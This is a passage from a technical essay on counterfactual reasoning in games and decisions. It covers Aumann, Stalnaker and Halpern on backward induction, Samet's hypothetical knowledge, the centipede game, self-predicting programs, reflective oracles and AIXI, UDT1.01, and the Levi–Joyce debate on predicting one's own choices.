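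If Bob thinks Ann will make another mistake at point 3 with probability q, his expected payoff from going on is 3(1 − q). Stopping gives him 1, which is better if q is above 2/3. The condition is usually weaker in formal models of this game, where a player counts as rational unless he knows of another strategy with a higher payoff. Bob may then stop as soon as he can't rule out a mistake.

### Two theorems that seem to contradict each other

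Aumann (1995), in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality*, proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games of perfect information, where everyone sees all earlier moves. His model uses the same partitions as his theorem on disagreement. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that each state in the model also includes a strategy for every player, and that players know their own strategies. The theorem needs a condition that makes the backward induction outcome unique, such as no player getting the same payoff from two different endings.

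Aumann uses "rationality" to mean *substantive rationality*, which requires a player to act rationally at all their points, including those they know play won't reach. The proof is not in doubt. In *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, Capretta checked it with Coq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

At a 1998 conference round table on the subject, according to Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Aumann stated his theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies backward induction, and Stalnaker then stated that it does not. Halpern showed that both were right, because they had interpreted the counterfactual "if the player were to reach this point, they would act rationally there" differently.

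His model adds a *selection function* f. For a state w and a point v, f(w, v) is the closest state to w in which play reaches v. It has to meet three conditions:

- Play does reach v in f(w, v).
- If play already reaches v in w, then f(w, v) is w itself.
- From v onwards, the players' strategies are the same in f(w, v) as in w.

Pacuit and Roy apply this to a model of the three-move game with five states.

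| State | Ann at 1 | Bob at 2 | Ann at 3 | Result for each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | stop | stop | go on | 2 |
| w2 | go on | stop | go on | 1 |
| w3 | go on | stop | stop | 1 |
| w4 | go on | go on | go on | 3 |
| w5 | go on | go on | stop | 0 |

Ann always knows which state she is in. So does Bob, except that he can't tell w2 from w3.

In the actual state, w1, Ann stops at once. Both players know that the state is w1, so everything true there is common knowledge between them, including that Ann would go on at point 3. Is Bob's instruction to stop at point 2 rational?

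On Aumann's reading, whether Bob is rational at point 2 depends on what he knows in w1. He knows that Ann would go on at point 3, so he knows that stopping would get him 1 and going on would get him 3. He is therefore irrational at point 2, and w1 is not a counterexample to Aumann's theorem.

On Stalnaker's reading, whether Bob is rational depends on what he would know if play reached point 2. The closest state in which it does is w2, where he can't rule out w3. In w3, Ann stops at point 3, and going on would get Bob nothing. He doesn't know that going on is better, so stopping is rational. Ann is rational too. At point 1 she knows that Bob would stop, and the closest state in which play reaches point 3 is w4, where she chooses 3 over 0. So in w1 both are rational in Stalnaker's sense, this is common knowledge, and each gets 2 instead of 3.

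Bob's doubt in w2 would be mistaken. Ann would go on at point 3 in that state, because the selection function has to leave her remaining moves unchanged. Only Bob's knowledge changes. If o is what Bob actually observes and o′ is reaching point 2, Aumann and Stalnaker both ask whether his act A(o′) is rational, but Aumann judges it against the beliefs B(o) and Stalnaker against B(o′).

Halpern expressed the difference as a fourth condition on the selection function. If a player considers some combination of strategies from v onwards possible in the state f(w, v), the player must also consider it possible in w. With this condition, common knowledge of Stalnaker's kind of rationality does imply backward induction.

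1. In the closest state where play reaches point 3, Ann is rational, so she goes on. Her move there is the same as her move in the actual state. Because rationality is common knowledge, this also holds in every state that either player considers possible.
2. In the closest state where play reaches point 2, the fourth condition prevents Bob from having new doubts about Ann's later move. He knows she would go on, so he goes on too.
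3. Play always starts at point 1, so Ann's choice there depends on what she actually knows. She knows that going on leads to 3, so she doesn't stop.

The five-state model breaks the fourth condition because Bob considers w3 possible in w2, but in w1 he had ruled out Ann stopping at point 3. The condition only stops players from acquiring new doubts. To hold their beliefs fixed, it would also have to stop them from losing old doubts, but Halpern left that requirement out because the theorem holds without it.

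Stalnaker's reading is the more natural account of what Bob would do on another observation. An agent responds to an observation using the beliefs it has after making that observation, as the barometer agent does on "low". But this reading requires us to know what Bob would believe at a point he was certain play would never reach, and conditioning doesn't determine those beliefs.

### Which belief Bob gives up

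Before play begins in w1, Bob believes that Ann is rational and that she expects him to stop. If she goes on, at least one of these beliefs is false. If he gives up the belief that she is rational, he has a reason to stop. If he instead concludes that she expected him to go on, her move is rational, since a player who passes up 2 is presumably aiming for 3. He then has good reason to go on.

Stalnaker's theorem requires only that Bob be allowed to give up his belief in Ann's rationality. It doesn't show that he would or should. If Ann's mistakes were independent trembles, one would hardly affect the probability of another, and Bob would go on. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* quotes, Stalnaker denies that games call for a special concept of rationality and compares other agents' acts to chance events and natural disasters.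 Bob should therefore interpret Ann's move much as he would a needle off the scale, using whatever he believes about how such things happen.

According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view by 2012 was that rationality together with *common strong belief* in rationality leads to backward induction. Battigalli and Siniscalchi introduced this approach in 2002. A player strongly believes that another is rational if they keep believing this until they receive information that contradicts it. Ann doesn't contradict her rationality by going on, because that is her best move if she expects Bob to go on as well. So Bob must keep believing that she is rational, and therefore that she would go on at point 3. He goes on, and Ann does too if she believes that he reasons this way.

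Strong belief seems to explain the example better than either theorem at the round table. Bob may revise his beliefs, but he first has to try to explain the other player's move as rational. Strong belief gives no guidance once a player has done something that no expectation could justify, such as passing up a payoff of 3 for a certain 0.

### Samet's hypothetical knowledge

In the models of Aumann and Halpern, each state specifies Bob's strategy. Samet (1993) objected to this in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, a working paper he published in revised form in 1996. His example is a two-move game. Alice can stop, which pays both players 2, or hand the move to Bob, who then chooses between 1 each and 3 each. A model of this game could have a single state, in which Alice stops and Bob's strategy is to choose 1 each. Bob never moves in that state, so nothing that happens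 in it makes "if Bob moved, he would choose 1 each" true and "if Bob moved, he would choose 3 each" false, and the person who built the model decided which is true.

Samet therefore had each state record only what the players actually do, and derived their strategies from what they think they would do. To this end he gave every player a *hypothesis transformation* T. If the player's information is the cell P, then T(P, H) is the cell that the player thinks they would be in if the hypothesis H were true. It has to meet two conditions:

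- T(P, H) contains at least one state in which H is true.
- If P already contains such a state, T(P, H) is P, so a hypothesis that the player considers possible changes nothing.

The player *hypothetically knows* an event E, given H, if E holds throughout T(P, H). Bob's strategy at a point is the act he hypothetically knows he would take if play reached it. Samet expresses this with the material conditional "if play reaches the point, Bob does a". The conditional isn't trivially true here, because Bob evaluates it in a cell that includes a state where play reaches the point. Samet proves that Bob hypothetically knows the conditional for exactly one act a.

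In Samet's model, players have complete insight into these hypothetical states of mind. They know all their own hypotheses, and for any event they can tell whether they would know it. The barometer agent had that kind of insight when it calculated B(low) from its prior. Samet's players instead get the cell they would be in from the transformation, without calculating anything, and the two conditions leave a lot of freedom in choosing that cell.

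Samet also judges a player's rationality only by what they do at points that play reaches. A player is irrational at such a point if, for some amount x, they know their act will yield less than x but think another act would have yielded at least x. Common knowledge that all players are rational in this sense doesn't lead to backward induction.

It is not even enough to add common knowledge that all players think they would be rational at each of their own points. The three-move game shows why, using a model with four states, one for each way the game can end, in which both players always know the state. Ann stops at point 1 and thinks that if she had gone on, Bob would have stopped. Bob thinks that if she had gone on, he would have gone on too, and so would she at point 3. Ann's choice is rational given her hypothesis, and Bob thinks he would have acted rationally. Since both know the state,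 Ann knows that Bob thinks he would go on, but the model allows her to think that he would stop.

Samet's solution is to require hypotheses about hypotheses. There is *common hypothesis of node rationality* in the three-move game if three things hold:

- Ann is rational at point 1.
- Ann thinks that if play reached point 2, Bob would be rational there.
- Ann thinks that if play reached point 2, Bob would think that if it reached point 3, she would be rational there.

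Play therefore takes the backward induction path. This result depends entirely on the hypotheses of the player who moves first. Once Ann goes on, she knows what she had supposed about Bob in that case, so his hypotheses are as she supposed.

A further theorem shows that, for any point off the backward induction path, the players also share the hypothesis that somebody would have been irrational if play reached it. The condition then looks strange, because it requires them to assume that a player who has just made a mistake will act rationally from then on, which Stalnaker's Bob refuses to assume.

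Samet thought that hypothetical knowledge could not be reduced to ordinary counterfactuals combined with ordinary knowledge. In *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning*, Halpern (1999) showed that it can. His construction lets each player have a different selection function, so Ann and Bob can disagree about what would have happened if she had gone on.

### Binmore's objection and Aumann's reply

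Much of the debate about backward induction concerns Robert Rosenthal's *centipede game*, in which backward induction ends the game at the first move. The three-move version below uses the payoffs from Aumann's *On the Centipede Game* (1998).

| | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at point 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops at point 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ann stops at point 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 6 |

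At point 3 Ann prefers 4 to 3, so she stops. At point 2 Bob therefore compares 4 with 3 and stops, and at point 1 Ann compares 2 with 1 and stops.

Ken Binmore had questioned this reasoning since 1987. In *Rationality and Backward Induction*, he argues that a rational player stays on the path because of what the player believes would happen after leaving it. But leaving it would be irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore this evidence of irrationality in choosing their responses. A model of a player therefore has to allow for irrational behaviour too. Binmore adds that Aumann insists his theorem has no implications for what players would do off the path. If so, Binmore replies, the theorem can't show that staying on the path is rational either, because judging an act requires asking what would have happened after a different one.

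Binmore prefers a different equilibrium of the three-move centipede, in which Ann still stops at once but Bob would go on with probability 1/3. With the payoffs above, going on would then give Ann an expected payoff of 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2, the same as stopping, so stopping is no longer her only rational choice. Bob's randomizing doesn't affect his payoff as long as play never reaches him. If play did reach him, he would be indifferent only if he believed Ann had a one-in-three chance of going on again at point 3, against her interest, since going on would then give him an expected payoff of 6 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 = 4, the same as stopping. So this equilibrium makes sense at point 2 if Bob treats Ann's surprising first move as some evidence that she would make another.

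Aumann published a reply to Binmore in 1996, and his 1998 paper restates the usual form of the objection. According to the objection, the argument that Ann will stop relies on what would happen if she went on, but rationality would then no longer be common knowledge, so the argument would lose its basis. Aumann calls this objection unsound. He then shows that he doesn't need to settle it for the centipede, because it is enough there to suppose common knowledge at the start of *material rationality*, which means that both players will act rationally at the points that play actually reaches.

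1. If play reaches point 3, Ann stops there and gets 4.
2. So if play could reach point 3, Bob would have gone on at point 2 knowing that this got him 3 instead of 4. He is rational wherever he moves, so play never reaches point 3.
3. So if play could reach point 2, Ann would have gone on at point 1 knowing that Bob would stop and leave her with 1 instead of 2. Play therefore ends at point 1.

The argument requires us to judge players by what they know when they move, not by what they knew at the start. It doesn't require anyone to act rationally at a point that play doesn't reach. In an example of Aumann's, Bob can't tell beforehand whether Ann will go on at point 1 and stop at point 3, or stop at point 1 and (if she somehow got there) go on at point 3. Play reaches Bob at point 2, so he knows that Ann went on at point 1 and will stop at point 3. He makes a mistake by going on, because he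 ends up with 3 when he could have had 4. Judged by what he knew at the start, this was no clear mistake, because going on would have paid 6 if Ann were going to go on at point 3, although in that case she would have stopped at point 1 and Bob would never have had to move.

Aumann's reply works for the centipede, but he says that common knowledge of material rationality doesn't generally lead to backward induction. For example, it doesn't do so in the game where each player gets 3 for going through. If Ann stops at point 1 because she expects Bob to stop at point 2, she is rational at the only point that play reaches, and Bob never moves, so he does nothing irrational. In the centipede, Ann's backward induction move is to stop, and each step of the proof identifies a mistake in a move somebody has actually made. In the other game, her backward induction move is to go on, but a belief about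 a move that nobody makes deters her, so the disagreement over counterfactuals remains.

Binmore also thought the formal literature had little to offer. "Inventing fancy formalisms serves only to confuse matters," he wrote, since the question is almost always whether a model is the right one rather than whether someone has analysed it correctly. Halpern's result is a good answer to this because it reduces the disagreement between two theorists to a single condition on Bob's beliefs, and readers can then ask whether that condition is reasonable.

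### Leaving the counterfactuals out, or letting them do more

Some later work weakened Aumann's assumption. Balkenborg and Winter (1997), in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, found that players need to know only about one another's rationality at later points, not at earlier ones. Under Andrés Perea's similar condition, *common belief in future rationality*, each player believes, whatever has happened so far, that the others will be rational from now on and that they believe the same of everyone else. Bob may then think that Ann blundered at point 1, as long as he doesn't expect another blunder at point 3. He goes on in the three-move game and stops in the centipede, as backward induction requires. Binmore would still say that a blunder is evidence about future blunders, but the assumption he rejects is now explicit.

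Bonanno (2013), in *An epistemic characterization of generalized backward induction*, used dynamic models, which follow the players' beliefs over time, to reach conceptually the same condition as Perea. In other work, Bonanno adopted material rationality and Samet's idea of states that describe behaviour instead of strategies. Such a model need not assign Ann a move at point 3 in a state where she stops at point 1. It still has to address what others expect of her, because a player about to move has to predict what would follow each option.

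Those predictions can stay wrong indefinitely. Bonanno discusses *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players may hold false beliefs about moves as long as nothing they observe contradicts them. In one of his examples, player 1 expects player 3 to choose L, while player 2 expects R. At least one of them is wrong, but play never reaches player 3, so neither has a reason to change their mind. The resulting play can't occur in any Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is best against the strategies the others actually have.

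Other authors applied counterfactuals to games in which players move only once and don't see each other's choices. Analyses of these games usually assume that if one player switched strategies, the others' strategies would stay the same. Zambrano instead evaluated each switch at the closest world where it occurs, and allowed the player's beliefs to differ there. Common knowledge of rationality then no longer guarantees *rationalizable* choices, meaning best responses to beliefs about the other players' choices, where those choices are themselves best responses to such beliefs, and so on.

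*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) drops the usual assumption that the other players' strategies would stay the same if one player switched. A *translucent* player believes that if she switched strategies, another player might switch too, perhaps because her intentions show. The paper replaces common knowledge of rationality with *common counterfactual belief of rationality*, which means that each player is rational, believes that the others would still be rational even if she switched strategies, believes that they would also still hold this belief, and so on. The others could change their strategies if she switched, as long as they stayed rational.

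Cooperation can be rational for a player whose change of strategy might be detected. *Translucent Players (2016)* considers a player who believes that, with probability α, the other would detect a switch from cooperating to defecting and defect too. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5. A cooperator who considers defecting then expects 5(1 − α) + 1 × α = 5 − 4α, which is less than 3 when α is above 1/2. An opaque player, for whom α is zero, should defect. For a translucent player, the value of defecting depends on how the other would respond after noticing, which a player who expects to cooperate will never see.

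## How an agent can compute its own answer, and what it costs

Bob has to guess what Ann would do at a point she avoids, but an agent that asks the same question about itself contains the function it is asking about. It can look up the answer in a stored table, run its own program on the other observation, or prove a statement about what the program would return.

### Table, program and proof

The barometer agent's table has two rows, so finding A(low) takes one step. But someone had to compute each row beforehand, and the table grows quickly if the agent makes several observations in sequence.

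An agent without a table can run its program on "low" while the barometer reads "high". This takes about as much computation as processing a real "low" reading. If the program takes six seconds per reading and the agent has ten seconds before its bus leaves, it can't both decide what to do and find out what it would have done if the reading were "low". The simulated run must also return the word "take" without making the agent reach for the umbrella, and it must reproduce any fault in the real machine, such as the loose wire on the "low" side.

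To run a copy of itself, a program needs its own text. It can't simply contain a full quotation of itself, because it would then have to be longer than itself. The usual solution is to quote only the instructions and rebuild the rest. Suppose the agent has these instructions, followed by a quotation of them:

1. If the reading is "low", do the arithmetic for "low" and return the act.
2. If the reading is "high", write out the quoted text below, first without quotation marks and then again with them.
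3. Run the result on "low" and note the answer. Then do the arithmetic for "high" and return the act.

Step 2 yields the complete program because the unquoted copy reproduces the instructions and the quoted copy reproduces the quotation. Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) guarantees that a similar construction exists for any computation that uses its own text. In most programming languages, a function can just call itself by name.

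Proving what a program returns can take less computation than running it when one proof covers many inputs. Suppose the barometer had a dial with a million positions, and the probability of rain fell steadily as the needle rose. The agent could prove once that it takes the umbrella at every position below the one where the probability falls to 0.3, without running the program on any of them. For a single input, the record of a finished run is a proof of the result, so an unlimited search will find a proof whenever the program returns an act, but the search often takes much longer than running the program. An agent that searches for proofs about the act it is now choosing also risks finding the self-fulfilling proof of the five-and-ten problem.

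### Programs that no program can predict

An agent with access to its own text can run itself on another observation, but the run may never end, and no general method can predict the result of every run. Suppose a program called Predict could take any program and any reading and always return, in finite time, the act that the program would perform. Then someone could write a program called Contrary that runs Predict on Contrary's own text and the current reading, and performs a different act from the one Predict returns. Predict would be wrong about Contrary, so Predict can't exist. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

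In 1987 Binmore applied this reasoning to game players modelled as computing machines. A perfectly rational machine should be able to predict any opponent whose design it knows. But some opponents may also be predicting the machine, and no machine can predict all such opponents and still make its own move.

These results don't prevent the barometer agent from finding A(low), because its program returns an act on every reading and doesn't use a prediction of itself to do so. The problem with Contrary arises only because it receives a prediction of the act it is about to perform. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related claim that we can't always predict a free agent's acts, even if we have full information about the agent and its situation and the agent doesn't randomize. Contrary is a simple deterministic example, at least when the predictor has to show it the prediction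 first.

### When two answers depend on each other

Suppose the agent's program starts by computing A(high) when its input is "low", and A(low) when its input is "high". A run on "low" then starts a run on "high", which starts another run on "low", and so on forever, so no run returns an act.

An infinite regress doesn't mean that there is no consistent answer. Imagine an agent that, on each reading, either copies what it would do on the other reading or reverses it. There are three cases:

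| Rule on "low" | Rule on "high" | Deterministic solutions | Solutions with randomizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | copy | always take; always leave | any probability of taking, the same on both readings |
| reverse | reverse | take only on "low"; take only on "high" | any two probabilities of taking that add up to 1 |
| copy | reverse | none | probability 1/2 on both readings |

If both rules are "copy", the agent has two consistent policies and no reason to prefer either. Running the program finds neither, but a search for proofs finds one if the agent takes the umbrella whenever it can prove that it would do so on the other reading. The search then succeeds on both readings, by the same use of Löb's theorem that makes two copies of a program cooperate, so the agent always takes the umbrella.

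No method of reasoning helps when the agent copies on "low" and reverses on "high", because copying requires A(low) and A(high) to be the same and reversing requires them to differ. If the agent can randomize, let p be the probability that it takes the umbrella on "low" and r the probability that it takes it on "high". Copying then requires p = r and reversing requires r = 1 − p, so p and r must both be 1/2.

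An engineer might try to stop the regress by limiting its depth. Suppose the innermost run simply returns "take".

| Depth | Act on "low" | Act on "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | take | take |
| 1 | take | leave |
| 2 | leave | leave |
| 3 | leave | take |
| 4 | take | take |

The acts repeat every four levels, and on each reading half of the levels give "take". The depth limit makes the agent deterministic again and lets it finish, but its answer depends on an arbitrary choice of limit. The agent also no longer follows its rules exactly, because at each level it responds to a shallower version of itself.

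### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A *reflective oracle* is a hypothetical device that gives all programs consistent randomized solutions at once. A program can query it about whether some program returns "take" with a probability above x, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above x and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly x, the oracle may answer at random, with odds that keep its answers consistent. A fixed-point theorem of the kind John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria shows that such odds always exist.

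Suppose that when the agent observes "low", it asks whether its probability of taking the umbrella on "high" is above 1/2, and takes the umbrella if the answer is yes. When it observes "high", it asks the same question about "low", and leaves the umbrella if the answer is yes.

1. If the probability of taking it on "low" were above 1/2, the agent would certainly leave it on "high". The oracle would then answer no on "low", and the agent would certainly leave it there as well, which is a contradiction.
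2. If that probability were below 1/2, the agent would certainly take the umbrella on "high", and therefore also on "low", which is again a contradiction.
3. So the probability is exactly 1/2. To produce it, the oracle has to answer the question on "low" at random, which it may do only if the probability of taking the umbrella on "high" is also 1/2.

The oracle makes this solution work, but no ordinary program can do the oracle's job for all programs, and the agent no longer has a single act for each reading. We could count the oracle's answer as part of the observation, which would make the agent deterministic again. But on a "high" morning the agent still couldn't work out what it would do on "low", because it wouldn't know which answer the oracle would give then.

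Researchers have used reflective oracles to repair AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers all computable environments, gives more weight to simpler ones, and plans its actions accordingly. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) explains that AIXI treats its own actions as inputs to the environment and predicts only what comes back. One could make it predict its own actions too, but AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include its own behaviour, and there is no guarantee that it would learn to predict itself. With a reflective oracle, programs that can use the oracle can compute the agent's policy, and the agent's hypotheses include those programs.

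Wyeth calls the resulting agent self-reflective AIXI. It predicts its actions and observations together and plans one step at a time, treating its later actions as uncertain. This would help, for example, a robot cleaning up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Plain AIXI would keep entering those rooms because it plans to behave properly once inside, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it misbehaves there.

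But an agent that learns about its own acts from experience may never find out what it would do in a new situation. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent that swims very well wants to reach a neighbouring island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put 5 and drowning 0. The agent jumps in only if it thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to swim. If it starts out less confident, it stays on land and never learns that it would have swum. An agent that could run its program on the observation "in the water" would know before jumping that it would swim.

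Wyeth tried to prove that an agent confident enough about its environment and its own policy acts almost optimally. The post now marks this theorem as broken, because the agent may undervalue acts that it doesn't take, and Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated. An agent that reads its own source code would presumably become nearly certain of its later acts. It could still condition on acts it doesn't expect to perform, because it never gives any finite history probability zero, but how it behaves as the probabilities of those acts approach zero is an open problem.

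### Counting policies

The amount of computation grows much faster if the agent compares whole policies instead of finding one value of its function. Suppose it acts three times, with two possible acts each time, and makes one of two observations between consecutive acts. It performs the first act after no observations, the second after one of two histories of observations, and the third after one of four. (A history doesn't need to list the agent's earlier acts, because the policy determines them.) A policy assigns one of two acts to each of these 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies.

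| Steps | Histories | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

With k observations (k at least 2), m acts and n steps, there are (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1) histories, and m raised to that power policies. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies doubly exponentially. A table for one ten-step policy fits on a few pages, but no computer could go through all the ten-step policies.

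An agent usually doesn't have to check every policy, because it can find the best act for each history separately, as Savage's shopper did with the grapes. It can't do this if a predictor responds to the whole policy. In *UDT1.01*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Diffractor (2024) points out that for any policy there is an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes every other. An agent that might face any of these environments can't safely leave a policy unchecked.

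Even describing such an environment is a huge task. With three steps, the description needs the probability of the next observation after each of the 7 histories under each of the 128 policies, or 896 numbers. Diffractor therefore proposes looking at environments where each act's effect on each of these probabilities doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Each probability is then a constant plus one contribution from each of the 7 acts, so 7 × 8 = 56 numbers are enough. With ten steps, this reduces the description from about 9 × 10³¹⁰ numbers to about a million. The agent can store even less by tracking only how each act affects its expected utility, without working out which situations the act affects. The amount of information still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations could slow this growth, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to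 do it.

### Results of one's own reasoning

An agent that fills in a table has to calculate something for each row, and the result affects what it writes there. The barometer agent writes "take" in the "low" row because 30/40 is 0.75. If the result had been 0.2, it would have written "leave". Diffractor concludes that such results work like observations, because the agent receives them as data and they affect its acts.

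On this view, a *plannable observation*, such as "low", is one for which the agent can choose a response in advance. An *unplanned observation* is one for which it can't or didn't. The expected utility that the agent calculates for an act is usually an unplanned observation, and so is its estimate of how its policy affects other people.

No table can cover everything that the agent will respond to, even with added rows for these results, such as "low, and the calculation gives 0.75" and "low, and the calculation gives 0.2". To fill in the new rows well, the agent has to do more calculations, whose results it hasn't planned for either. The added rows also make planning much harder. Suppose that in the three-step problem the agent gets one yes-or-no result from its own reasoning before each act. The first act then depends on one of 2 possible results, the second on one of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations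 of results and observations, and the third on one of 32. That makes 42 cases instead of 7, and about 4.4 trillion policies instead of 128.

The agent's function still has a single value for each observation, because the program and the observation together determine every result of the reasoning. But until the agent has done that reasoning, its later act looks random to it, and it has to estimate A(o′). It could do this with a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has settled them. For example, a logical inductor learns to give a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a given remote digit of π is a 7. It could likewise assign a probability to "A(o′) is 'take'" and revise it as it computed more.

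### What UDT1.01 is meant to do

Under *updateless decision theory* (UDT), an agent follows the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, whatever it has since observed, because predictors may respond to the policy. The standard version, UDT1.1, compares all policies before the first observation. This search takes computation, and Diffractor objects that the agent must also start with a prior containing an enormous amount of information about the environment. Nobody explains how the agent got that information.

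A UDT1.01 agent decides what to do after each observation instead of planning everything in advance. It estimates how its expected utility would change if it became slightly more likely to perform each available act, then performs the act with the greatest improvement. For effects on the future, it uses its present beliefs. For effects on situations in which it would have observed something else, it uses the beliefs it last held before it knew which situation it was in. For effects on the past, where somebody may have predicted the act, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that the prediction affected.

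Diffractor illustrates an early form of the method with a game. The agent can accept a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster, which pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The probability that the monster is prepared equals the probability p that the agent fights. The expected payoff is therefore

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²,

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 0.5625. Becoming slightly more likely to fight changes the payoff at the rate 0.5 − 2p. So the agent fights if it expects to fight with a probability below 1/4, and otherwise takes the safe reward.

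Suppose the agent plays repeatedly, starts with p at zero, and then sets p to the share of earlier rounds in which it fought. It fights in round 1, then in rounds 6, 10, 14 and every fourth round after that. Although the agent is deterministic, the share of rounds in which it fights approaches the best probability. This works only if the monster can't predict the agent any better than the agent predicts itself. A monster that ran the agent's program would be ready in exactly the rounds in which the agent fights.

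Diffractor claims that UDT1.01 is optimal among small changes to an agent's policy. Whatever rule the agent follows after a plannable observation, mixing in a little UDT1.01 does at least as well as mixing in a little of any other rule. The agent can still end up with a policy that only a larger change would improve. Suppose a predictor pays 10 if the agent would leave the umbrella on both readings, 5 if it would take the umbrella on both, and nothing otherwise. An agent that always takes the umbrella loses by becoming slightly more likely to leave it on either reading, so it keeps taking it and gets 5 instead of 10.

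The method also assumes that deciding later is usually better, because the agent then knows more. This assumption fails if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable way, or if it faces an opponent who notices a commitment made now but is too unsophisticated to predict a later choice. UDT1.01 includes a correction for such cases. Diffractor still considers the assumptions behind the optimality result worryingly strong, and found that a logical inductor could not simply supply the beliefs the method needs. The series was planned as ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but its index listed only five in December 2025.

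### Predicting the act one is choosing

In the monster game, the agent uses a prediction of its own action while it is still deciding what to do. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that a deliberating agent should not assign probabilities to its own options, a view Levi summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction."

Levi's main argument in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) is about a person who prefers option a to option b and can buy a bet that pays a fixed stake if they choose a. They should pay any price up to the stake, because they can choose a and collect. If the price of a fair bet measures belief, they are already certain that they will choose a. But then b is not a real option for them, so they have nothing left to decide. Levi claims that if such probabilities also determine expected values, they leave principles of rational choice with no role. He doesn't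 claim that the probabilities are contradictory.

On a "high" morning, the barometer agent values leaving the umbrella at 8.33 and taking it at 7. It should pay up to 2 for a bet that pays 2 if it leaves the umbrella, which suggests a probability of 1. If the bet instead pays 2 for taking the umbrella, taking it is worth 9 minus the price of the bet, so the agent should pay up to 0.67, which suggests a probability of 1/3. The two probabilities add up to more than 1. If the second bet paid only 1, the agent would not buy it at any price, and the probability of taking the umbrella would seem to be zero. These prices depend on how much money it takes to change the agent's decision, so they don't measure what it expects to do.

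Critics accept that bets don't work here but reject Levi's conclusion. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, questions whether probabilities and betting rates are as closely linked as Levi's argument requires. James Joyce's reply, *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), likewise argues that the argument relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief. Levi and Spohn also argue that probabilities for one's own options are useless even if they exist, because they play no part in evaluating those options. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) disagrees and suggests many theoretical roles for these probabilities.

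Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, gives act probabilities a role in cases where choosing an act is evidence about what the act would cause. He discusses an agent deciding whether to shoot a tyrannical king. Killing the king is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Thirty per cent of people have a brain lesion that makes them miss, and 70 per cent of those with the lesion shoot. Of those without it, 10 per cent shoot, and they never miss.

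At first, shooting is worth 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, so the agent leans towards it. But 75 per cent of those who shoot have the lesion, and at that probability shooting is worth −5. If the agent leans towards not shooting, the probability of the lesion drops to 12.5 per cent and shooting is worth 7.5. Each answer therefore leads the agent to the opposite one, as it does for the agent that copies on one reading and reverses on the other.

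Joyce's solution is to let the agent adjust its probabilities until both acts are equally good, which happens when the probability of the lesion is 1/2. If the agent holds fixed the statistics on how the lesion affects behaviour, its probability of shooting is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. If it instead holds fixed what each act indicates about the lesion, the probability is 0.6. Joyce prefers the first method but has no principled argument against the second. With both methods, the agent may rationally perform either act. Joyce now reads the final probabilities as the strength of the agent's motives rather than as straightforward predictions, which seems to concede part of Levi's point.

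Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce counts an intention as partly a self-fulfilling belief. Frank Ramsey, who developed the betting account of belief in the 1920s, thought an agent could have a belief about its own act only after forming the intention to do it. Liu and Price agree that an agent combined with a phone that predicts its choices from its shopping history has probabilities for its own acts. But both sides think a deliberating agent may set aside evidence about what it is likely to do, and Joyce calls it a fallacy to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should."

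They also agree that the restriction doesn't extend to other occasions. Levi lets people predict acts they are not deliberating about. Joyce limits the special freedom to acts the agent is currently deliberating about. Ramsey thought people could wonder about their own future conduct, as when someone asks "Shall I be able to keep it up?". A bet on what the barometer agent will do on the next "low" morning can therefore measure its belief, if the stake is too small to affect the act.

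The agent's program has the same asymmetry. When the agent observes "high", its program can call A(low) and get an answer, because A(low) doesn't depend on that call. But if the program has to call A(high) to compute A(high), each call starts another and none returns. The agent can learn A(high) only by finishing the calculation, and by then it has decided. If the agent instead chooses a whole policy on a "high" morning, it is also deciding what to do on "low", so Levi's objection applies to A(low) as well.

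## When the answers should change what the agent does now

On a "high" morning, the barometer agent can work out that it would have taken the umbrella on "low", but its choice should depend only on the one-in-six chance of rain it now faces. Answers about other observations matter when the act assigned to one observation affects the payoff after another, as it does once the neighbour pays for her prediction.

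### When the agent can ignore other observations

An agent loses nothing by considering only its actual observation if two conditions hold:

- Its policy doesn't affect the probability of any observation.
- The expected payoff after each observation depends only on the act the agent performs there.

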